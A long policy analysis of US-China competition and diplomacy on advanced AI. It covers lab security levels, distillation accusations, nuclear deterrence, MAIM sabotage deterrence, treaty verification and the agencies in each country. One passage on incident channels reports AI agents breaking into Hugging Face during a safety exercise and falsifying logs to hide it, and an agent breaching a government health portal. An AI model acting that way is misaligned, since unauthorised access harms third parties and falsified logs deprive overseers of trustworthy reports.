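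Protecting the weights would not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the techniques that make AI better, and proposes five similar security levels. Limiting how fast data can leave a building doesn't stop an employee from giving away some of these ideas in a short conversation. The ideas are also spread across code, documents and people's memories.

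### How secure the laboratories are in 2026

Outsiders have to guess how secure the laboratories are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate because no official figures were public. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would protect them from criminals but not from a determined state.

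The companies don't claim much more in their own documents. Anthropic has said that it meets a standard that should protect its weights from most attackers, which doesn't imply protection from the most capable states. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has recommended security ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, and reserved the highest level for AI that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. If the argument from speed is right, that is when the lead matters most. Even then, Google DeepMind would be aiming one level below what RAND thinks is necessary against a top-priority operation.

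*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model the company was releasing to only a few organisations. Using a model is very different from copying its weights, so the breach doesn't show that a spy could have stolen them. But RAND expects a company at SL3 to make sure its suppliers are as secure as it is, and if the report is accurate, this contractor didn't meet that standard.

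Security shows signs of improving. Anthropic delayed its next large training run, which shows that a company will sometimes give up speed for protection. In May 2026 a group of researchers published the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to specify what a data centre would need without making it too hard to work in. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach that level. But a standard only helps if companies follow it. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules and found that success depends on capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties.

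Security expertise can reverse a conclusion about strategy. A strategist might want the United States to get six months ahead and use the time to make its AI safe. If a counterintelligence officer persuades her that China could steal the model within weeks, she can no longer count on those six months, however good the alignment research is. The United States might pull ahead again, as it does in *AI 2027*, but she would still have to put security first or look for a plan that doesn't need a secret lead. She could reach this conclusion without knowing much about Chinese politics, because the laboratories also have to worry about Russia and North Korea.

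### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company that protected its weights perfectly would still sell access to its models, and a rival can train its own model on their answers, which is called distillation. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign groups, mostly in China, of doing this on a huge scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection.

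AI companies had already made similar accusations. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Outsiders can't easily check either figure because only Anthropic can see its records.

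That month the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also said that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They advised American companies to look for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscriptions, to share what they find, and to make their answers to suspected distillers slightly less useful.

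The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied to train R1 and V3, but it dates R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. GPT-5 might have contributed to a later version of V3, but not to the original R1. Despite their excellent intelligence on China, the agencies evidently needed someone who knew when the models were released. The accusation could still be true, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory for how much American models contributed to each Chinese one.

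Other evidence suggests that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and model design. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Z.ai's plans who blames better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay to its next flagship model, which suggests that distillation does help.

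Chips still matter more for the largest models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, when developers improve an existing model at particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds a new flagship model's basic abilities, depends on computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors, in remarks that leaked in July, that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

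China expertise helps in judging what role, if any, the Chinese government plays in the copying of American AI models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It found that government documents encourage distillation as a way to make small, cheap models for factories but don't call for copying American ones. An American official who saw only the word "distillation" in a Chinese plan might mistake it for an order to steal. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and improper copying begins, which is some evidence that the government didn't order the copying.

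The difference affects what Washington should ask for. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill before Congress that would authorise sanctions on the companies responsible. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to hold it back. American companies should block large-scale copying whatever Beijing's role is. Whether sanctions would do more good than harm depends on how Beijing would react, so China expertise is useful mainly for choosing the penalty.

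### What a decisive military advantage would require

Even if the leader keeps its model secure and reaches superintelligence first, it would still have to turn better AI into military power over a country with nuclear weapons. Since the Cold War, such countries have avoided all-out war largely because each expects that enough of the other's weapons would survive an attack to destroy it in return. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change this, because the leader might be able to destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike. The leader would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile missiles and the command systems that control them, and could try to shoot down any missiles the rival launched.

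Submarines are hard to find because seawater quickly absorbs light and most radio waves, leaving sound as the main way to detect them over long distances. AI could pick out a faint sound that human analysts would miss, but it can't find a signal that the sensors never recorded. A naval officer has no special ability to make the technical forecast of whether a superintelligence could invent a much better sensor. She would know more about how noisy each country's submarines are, where they patrol, and how many are usually at sea rather than in port, where they are easy to find without AI.

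Mobile missiles are easier to see but don't stay in one place. Suppose a satellite spots a missile truck and a warhead arrives 30 minutes later. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the attacker could track the truck and correct the warhead's course until ten minutes before impact, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres. Faster analysis therefore helps a lot, and how much AI could speed it up is a technical question. But the attacker also needs enough satellites or drones overhead and a weapon that can change course. Military specialists would ask how often the trucks move, how many of them are decoys and how well tunnels hide them.

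The attacker also has to find nearly everything. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, five will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only 0.6%. For an even chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3% per launcher. Good missile defences would lower this requirement, because they could intercept missiles from a few surviving launchers.

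This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others, which is why command systems matter so much. If an attacker could stop the order to retaliate from getting through, it wouldn't need to find every launcher. Whether AI could make such an attack work is partly a technical question, but it also depends on what crews do when they lose contact with their leaders, and countries prepare for this in very different ways. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so a surprise attack might do more damage there than in a country whose missiles are always ready. But China has also been building up its ability to launch as soon as it detects an attack, before its missiles can be destroyed.

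Specialists have disagreed about this since long before modern AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading nuclear scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. Nobody has tested whether they are right, and a government can't rehearse a first strike against a real opponent. An American president who ordered one would have to rely on a simulation, and could lose several American cities if it was wrong.

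Military planners also know how long it takes to get new weapons into service. A superintelligence might design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build thousands and the armed forces would have to install them. If this took three years, a lead of four to eight months would matter only if it grew or the leader kept its rival from catching up. Better AI might speed up the factories too, but then the strategist would have to forecast progress in robotics as well as software. Cyberweapons would be much quicker to deploy, so the case for a sudden advantage depends heavily on them.

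Few people can judge all of this. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, one speaker says that nuclear specialists don't necessarily follow the latest advances in AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider it an open question whether AI will let states escape retaliation. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, thinks that how AI affects nuclear deterrence may be the most important question in geopolitics.

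Military knowledge should make a strategist less confident that a small lead would be decisive, but it can't rule out that a much larger one would be, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. Chinese leaders might also take dangerous action if they believed the United States would soon be able to attack without facing retaliation, even if American military experts thought that belief was wrong.

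### Whether Beijing would sabotage an American project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this fear could be a source of stability. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state building superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Its rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack, and the threat might be enough to stop it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

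A nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival finished building its AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is feasible because the most advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

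Beijing would first have to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest threshold is an "intelligence recursion", recursive self-improvement with no human researchers involved. Satellites can't show who is running the experiments inside a data centre, so Beijing would need spies in the laboratory or access to its computers. Companies may also hand over the research to AI gradually, with no particular day when they cross the threshold.

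Beijing might also act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a critic, David Abecassis, who argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, and reply that most projections give it months or years. *AI 2027* gives a range from less than two months to almost four years, which covers both possibilities. If Chinese officials needed three months to notice the recursion, agree on a response and carry it out, they would be too late at the fast end of that range and have plenty of time at the slow end. Forecasting how long the recursion would take is a technical problem, but estimating how long officials would need to respond requires someone who knows how they make decisions in a crisis.

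Chinese leaders would also have to see the danger. Some critics doubt that states will have the foresight to consider such drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's importance as American ones. That assumption is sensible for a cautious planner, but an analyst who understands the argument still has to convince the leadership, which hasn't clearly decided that AGI is coming soon.

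Finally, rivals would have to be willing to risk American retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and the United States has thousands. In defending vague threats, they also point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. This shows that a vague threat can deter, but it may also show that rivals are afraid to attack important targets in the United States, which would include a data centre holding the country's most valuable technology.

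Even if Beijing could detect the project and was willing to attack it, the threat might not stop the Americans. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that a state loses its AI project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well take the chance. If winning the race is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and successful sabotage would cost it 10 in wasted money and equipment, racing is the better choice unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of success. If sabotage also brought a serious risk of war, raising the expected loss to 100, any chance of success above 50% would be enough to deter the state.

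Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't stop. Rivals could start with small acts of sabotage and threaten worse, which would show how seriously they took the project. They could direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, to push the state towards safer ones. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, leaving less for research, and if it carried on regardless, everyone would know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would carry on in the face of such a response. In the example, escalation makes sabotage more damaging to the state, and the need for protection makes racing less valuable. This is a fair answer, but slowing a race achieves less than preventing one, and small acts of sabotage could themselves start a war if the two governments interpreted them differently.

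Knowledge of China's leaders could reverse the conclusion. An American strategist who expected China to detect and wreck a project would have little reason to start one and good reason to negotiate. If specialists persuaded her that Chinese leaders would not notice in time, or would never risk an attack on American soil, MAIM would give her no reason to hold back. She might still oppose the project because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. That concern is half of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument, and it doesn't depend on China. If she favoured MAIM for other reasons, specialists could also help her state the threats in a way Beijing would understand.

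MAIM also conflicts with good security. China would find it much harder to steal from a laboratory that reached SL5, but also much harder to watch or disrupt it. MAIM depends on each side's projects staying visible and vulnerable to the other, and its supporters warn that heavy protection against sabotage could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will eventually rely less on espionage and more on verification, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. The United States could then protect its weights without leaving China to guess what it was building, if each government let the other's inspectors in.

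## International agreements and who in each government can keep them

Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would take an agreement, and somebody in each government would need the power to grant them access. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2024 but have not yet agreed to anything that the other side could check. Some of the obstacles are technical, but too few officials both understand advanced AI and can give orders to the companies, spies and soldiers that an agreement would restrict.

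### What an agreement has to settle

An agreement to limit AI needs a definition of what it covers, a threshold above which the limit applies, a way for each side to check on the other, and an official on each side with the authority to make people comply. Engineers can do most of the work on the threshold and much of it on checking. The definition depends partly on language and law, and which officials have the authority to enforce the agreement depends on each country's politics.

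A limit on the size of training runs would be the easiest to check. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report runs of more than 10^26 calculations. A run of that size would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about a month, in a data centre using more than 100 megawatts. Inspectors who knew how many chips a company had could work out the largest model it could have trained since their last visit. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing required fell by half every year, then after three years a company could match a model trained at the original limit with an eighth of the calculations.

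Counting chips would not help much to verify Amodei's waiting period, because it begins only after training. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with such rules. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think governments that combine these methods could eventually be confident of catching violations, but some of the technology still needs to be built or thoroughly tested.

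Combining methods gives its full benefit only if each would work in both countries. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 88% of the time. But a Chinese engineer who reported her employer to foreign inspectors might face prosecution for leaking state secrets. If the three methods that rely on people failed in China for this reason, the chance there would fall to about 66%. A China specialist would have pointed out this problem, which a hardware engineer with no knowledge of China would have missed. The specialist could also have predicted trouble with the method built into the chips, since Beijing objected to a tracker that Nvidia denied having installed.

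Specialists can also find subjects that both governments already say they care about. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found substantial overlap on matters such as transparent algorithms and reliable AI systems. These are sensible topics for a first meeting, but an official can favour reliable AI without accepting any limit on how powerful it becomes.

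### The official record since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies that would have to take part in such talks, the American delegation's leaders were the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

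That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. Biden and Xi announced no way to verify it. Verification may matter less here than for other promises, because neither president has an obvious reason to give that decision to a machine.

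The Chinese government announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing, but the US government had issued no matching statement by the time Asia Society published its analysis.

The next step, a US proposal for an AI incident alert system, came out of trade negotiations with China. Bessent put the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The system would let each government flag incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted.

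At a three-day summit in Washington that ended on 26 September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said he did not want to open up American AI to China because the United States was at least a year ahead. Testers have measured a lead of four to eight months.

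On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the NSC directed and wrote that rule. Chinese negotiators were therefore dealing with an official who offered cooperation on AI risks while helping to restrict their country's access to computing power. They might see him as hostile, or as someone with something to trade.

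Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November and met Xi the next day. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Americans made more specific claims after they returned home. On 20 November, Bessent described an understanding about AI in military decisions, and Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

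The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN, the only outlet to give a date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced that the round took place.

| Commitment | Threshold | Way to check | Who would have to comply |
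|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Any decision to use them | None announced | The two leaders and their nuclear forces |
| Warnings about AI incidents (Washington, 2026) | Not settled in public | None announced | AI companies, and the agencies they report to |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it) | "Major" operations, undefined | None announced | The armed forces |
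| Joint waiting period for self-improving AI (hypothetical) | A "much more capable" model, undefined | Would need access to data centres | AI companies |

### Reading both sides' statements

By comparing the official American and Chinese statements on the September agreement, a strategist can learn how the two governments' accounts differ. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House used its own name for the dialogue and said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". China's statement kept to "artificial intelligence".

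The phrase was Trump's term for all AI. CBS News quotes him explaining that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Someone who read only the American text might think that the two governments had agreed to discuss machines far more intelligent than people. Discovering what he meant required some knowledge of the president but no Chinese.

The claim that China had accepted the new name is more doubtful. A Chinese spokesperson soon referred to "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), which covered Bessent's speech in November, put "super intelligence" in quotation marks and otherwise used the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Trump later said that Xi liked the phrase too, but Xi may only have made a polite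 remark, and Chinese officials evidently didn't take it as an instruction to change their vocabulary.

The Chinese for "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng*, is also the usual translation of superintelligence in the strict sense. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the two governments are only talking, but it could cause serious trouble in a binding text. If a treaty limited *chaoji zhineng*, Chinese lawyers could argue that it didn't apply to any system now in existence.

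Another phrase from September is easy to misread in either language. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times reported. The qualification matters because the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier under the foreign ministry. The opening summary of Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* omits it, though the fuller account below includes it, so a reader who stopped at the summary might conclude that Beijing no longer counted Geneva. The full sentence shows only that trade officials had taken up the subject.

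The military understanding from Shenzhen depends even more on one side's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that in the days after the meeting the White House had not published its own account of what the leaders discussed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions from Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation approved by a general would break the first rule but could satisfy the second.

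Xi may have agreed to either, to both, or only to the general point about human control in China's account. Until there is a text, a strategist should not count his agreement as a limit on the Chinese army.

### When one government would have to call the other

The incident channel has a better chance of becoming useful, because officials could start with a simple list of incidents to report. Experts who spoke to VOA disagree about that list. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command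 systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Two incidents from 2026 show why the choice of trigger matters. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would probably have required Washington to tell Beijing, but Chan's might not have, because the break-in did not shut down anything comparable to a hospital. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Even Triolo's trigger would not have covered that breach, because it happened outside the United States and China, but a similar breach could easily happen in China.

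American secrecy law could make it harder to agree on a threshold. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a classified process for testing how dangerous advanced models are in cyberattacks. The benchmark that decides which models count as "covered" is secret, since publishing it could reveal what American cyber agencies can do. If American negotiators wanted to use the same threshold for the incident channel, they could not tell the Chinese what it was. They would have to declassify part of it or write a cruder one that both sides could read.

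A good AI engineer could propose a threshold for reporting incidents in an afternoon, and a good diplomat could draft the wording. But neither could make OpenAI or Alibaba report an incident to a government that might tell a rival.

### Which agencies would have to act

Asia Society maps the agencies in both countries that deal with advanced AI. The table is a simplified version.

| Task | United States | China |
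|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks; the NSA for cyber risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Controlling what companies release | No general licensing body | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
| Industry, planning and research | Commerce Department; White House science office | Industry ministry; planning commission; science ministry |
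| Intelligence and cyber defence | NSA and other intelligence agencies; CISA for cyber defence | State security ministry; public security ministry |
| Military use | Defense Department, including Cyber Command | People's Liberation Army (PLA) |
| Talking to the other side | Treasury, now in the lead; State Department | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, now in the lead; commerce and foreign ministries |

CAISI has more experience testing advanced models than any other American agency, but its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI are voluntary, and it can't stop a release. It is also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while they implemented the executive order. CAISI published its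 assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause was short or did not cover Chinese models.

The June order gives the government more access to new models but little more power. It encourages companies to hand over the most capable ones for classified testing up to 30 days before release, but they can refuse. The strongest tool American officials have used is the older export-control rules, which the Commerce Department invoked to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because foreign governments might find ways around its restrictions. American officials can therefore sometimes stop people from using a model, but no agency is generally responsible for deciding when to do so.

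The Energy Department could be more useful in negotiations than its name suggests. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models, under top-secret conditions, for their ability to help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society thinks technical exchanges may be easiest to begin on nuclear, chemical and biological risks, because neither government wants third parties to gain the ability to build such weapons. Cyber risks are more urgent, but they may be harder to discuss because each government regards the other as an attacker.

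In China, the CAC has the firmest control over what companies release. It runs the registration system that is the main hurdle for generative AI services, and it requires security assessments from developers of large language models. But it is primarily a censor, and Zhuang Rongwen, who has led it since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. The CAC's power over companies would help anyone enforcing an AI agreement, though its staff know more about controlling information than about whether a model could escape human control.

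Among the other agencies, the industry ministry sets technical standards, the planning commission influences investment and computing infrastructure, and the science ministry funds research. The state security and public security ministries have the cyber expertise, and would have strong views on letting foreigners into data centres. The PLA has units that watch commercial AI for breakthroughs the military could use. The foreign ministry represents China abroad, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct any of the others.

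He Lifeng's authority is limited too. He oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States, and people close to him have influence in the planning commission. But Ding Xuexiang, who ranks above him, is formally responsible for that commission and for science policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC. He Lifeng can probably keep a promise about tariffs, since tariffs are his job. He would need Ding, Cai or Xi to agree before he could keep one about how Chinese companies train their models. Bessent has a similar problem because the Treasury has a small AI staff and no power over the laboratories, though he has the president's confidence.

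A strategist who wanted a joint waiting period could spend years cultivating Chinese diplomats who have no power to deliver one. If she learned who controls training, she would still think the waiting period was a good idea, but she might try to persuade different people.

### Knowledge without power, and power without knowledge

In both countries, the people who know most about testing advanced models often have no power over companies, and the agencies with that power can't test the models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It makes it hard to turn a leader's promise into a working arrangement. Mistrust matters too, but even governments that fully trusted each other would need people who could define a dangerous capability and people who could act when a model had it.

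The clearest example is that China has no counterpart to CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading scientists and policy scholars presented in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris. Its supporters include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and doesn't test models itself, though several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it awkward to invite to a technical exchange with American officials.

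An American testing agency therefore has no obvious Chinese office to contact. Beijing could fix this by giving one or two of the network's members an official role, and Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push it to do so. Both sides would also have to agree on what testers may see. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it. In Washington, that sounds like a request for American technology, which Trump says he won't share.

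China has an official document that negotiators could use. A national standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by severity. An American who assumed that Chinese officials had no terms for these risks would waste time explaining them.

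Asia Society goes further and uses the gap to explain why the Geneva talks did not survive the change of American president. It says the main reason was that diplomats and NSC generalists ran the talks, instead of institutions with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. Its own description of the delegations is one reason to doubt this, since both American leaders held technology posts. The explanation fits the Chinese delegation better, because it came from a regional department, but China's government did not change in January 2025.

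A simpler explanation is that the talks ended because Biden left office and the new administration did not want to continue them. A delegation of machine-learning researchers would probably not have prevented that. The AI Safety Institute did survive the transition, renamed CAISI, but this is weak evidence that technical bodies last longer, because it was part of a permanent standards agency, while the Geneva channel depended on political appointees who left with Biden. And in 2026, two men who work mainly on trade and finance set up an incident channel within months. If Geneva had failed mainly because it relied on generalists, their talks should have struggled too.

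The staffing explanation has some support, because the change of president can't explain why there was no second round in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and Biden's departure. Technical staff might have found enough work to justify another meeting. But the approaching election and Chinese anger over chip controls could also have caused the delay.

Expertise probably affects what talks achieve more than whether they continue. Someone designing an agreement to last beyond January 2029 should worry mainly about whether the next president will want to keep it, and put as much of it as possible into law or agencies with permanent staff.

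### A strict treaty in a one-party state

A more ambitious agreement would test these institutions much harder. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, proposes that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan includes licences for powerful AI, a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and an international treaty to extend national rules. We can work out roughly what this would require of the agencies in Beijing.

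The CAC in its present form could not enforce such an agreement. Companies register with the CAC when they want to offer an AI service to the public, so it might never learn of a laboratory that trained a dangerous model for its own research. Somebody would have to supervise training itself. The planning commission knows about the large data centres and the industry ministry knows about the hardware, but assessing AI risks is not the main job of either.

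China's leaders could probably organise compliance with an international agreement faster than an American president could. The Communist Party can create a new agency, give it power over the ministries and tell state-backed companies to cooperate, without winning a vote against an organised opposition. The top leaders could also settle who was in charge, but training evaluators would still take time.

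Military research would be harder to inspect. The PLA doesn't answer to the CAC or the planning commission, so a civilian AI agency could not inspect its data centres without Xi's backing. A treaty that left out the PLA would leave room for a secret project. The most important question about China in such a treaty may therefore be what Xi believes about superintelligence and who could change his mind. Asia Society thinks some of the officials with the most influence on his views, such as Cai, may rarely meet foreigners.

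Even if Xi ordered compliance with a treaty, Americans would find it difficult to tell whether people had obeyed. In the United States, a company that broke the rules might face press exposure, a lawsuit or a congressional hearing. In China, the party oversees the press, the courts and the agency that would enforce the treaty. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on evidence from chips, electricity use and monitoring devices. The less Americans trust China's institutions, the more they need these technical checks to work, which is a better reason to fund verification research than any forecast of what Beijing will do.

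Chinese officials would also have doubts about whether the US would keep an agreement. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a president who can't get them can offer only a promise that the next president may drop. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and a Chinese economist told CNA that this left Trump less able to deliver what he had promised. The Democratic win could conceivably help an agreement on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to warnings about superintelligence in November by calling for a ban, though one House member's position is poor evidence of how 67 senators would vote.

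A treaty like the one *A Narrow Path* proposes could still be a good idea. If nobody can control superintelligence, both countries would be better off with a treaty, however their bureaucracies work. But a plan that asked Beijing to sign without working out how China would enforce the treaty would omit the hardest part.

### What AI safety specialists contributed

The summits of 2026 are some evidence that diplomacy on AI does not need AI safety specialists. The dialogue came out of a trade negotiation, and a treasury secretary and a vice-premier for finance were in charge. CAISI, the American agency with the most testing experience, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, according to Asia Society. The two presidents still agreed to talk about the risks, and their officials set up a channel for emergencies.

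The two governments' agreement was fairly easy to accept because neither has to slow down a project or admit an inspector. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. If he is right, a better-informed delegation would not have achieved much more. Specialists will make a larger difference if the politics improve, or if the two governments try to set a threshold for using the channel.

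Specialists outside government had already been meeting in Track 2 talks. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced joint statements in 2023 and 2024. Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another senior Tsinghua scientist, joined Western scientists in signing statements on red lines, meaning things that AI should never do. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a joint framework for managing the most serious risks. Asia Society considers Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, the most active link between the two countries' safety researchers. The second version of the Chinese government's framework, which covers loss of control, followed two months later.

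The timing is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it, because the officials could have read the same foreign papers or had their own reasons for the same worries. Bessent's hope of exchanging methods for testing models before release also resembles what safety researchers have recommended for years. He may have got the idea from them, the companies, or officials at CAISI.

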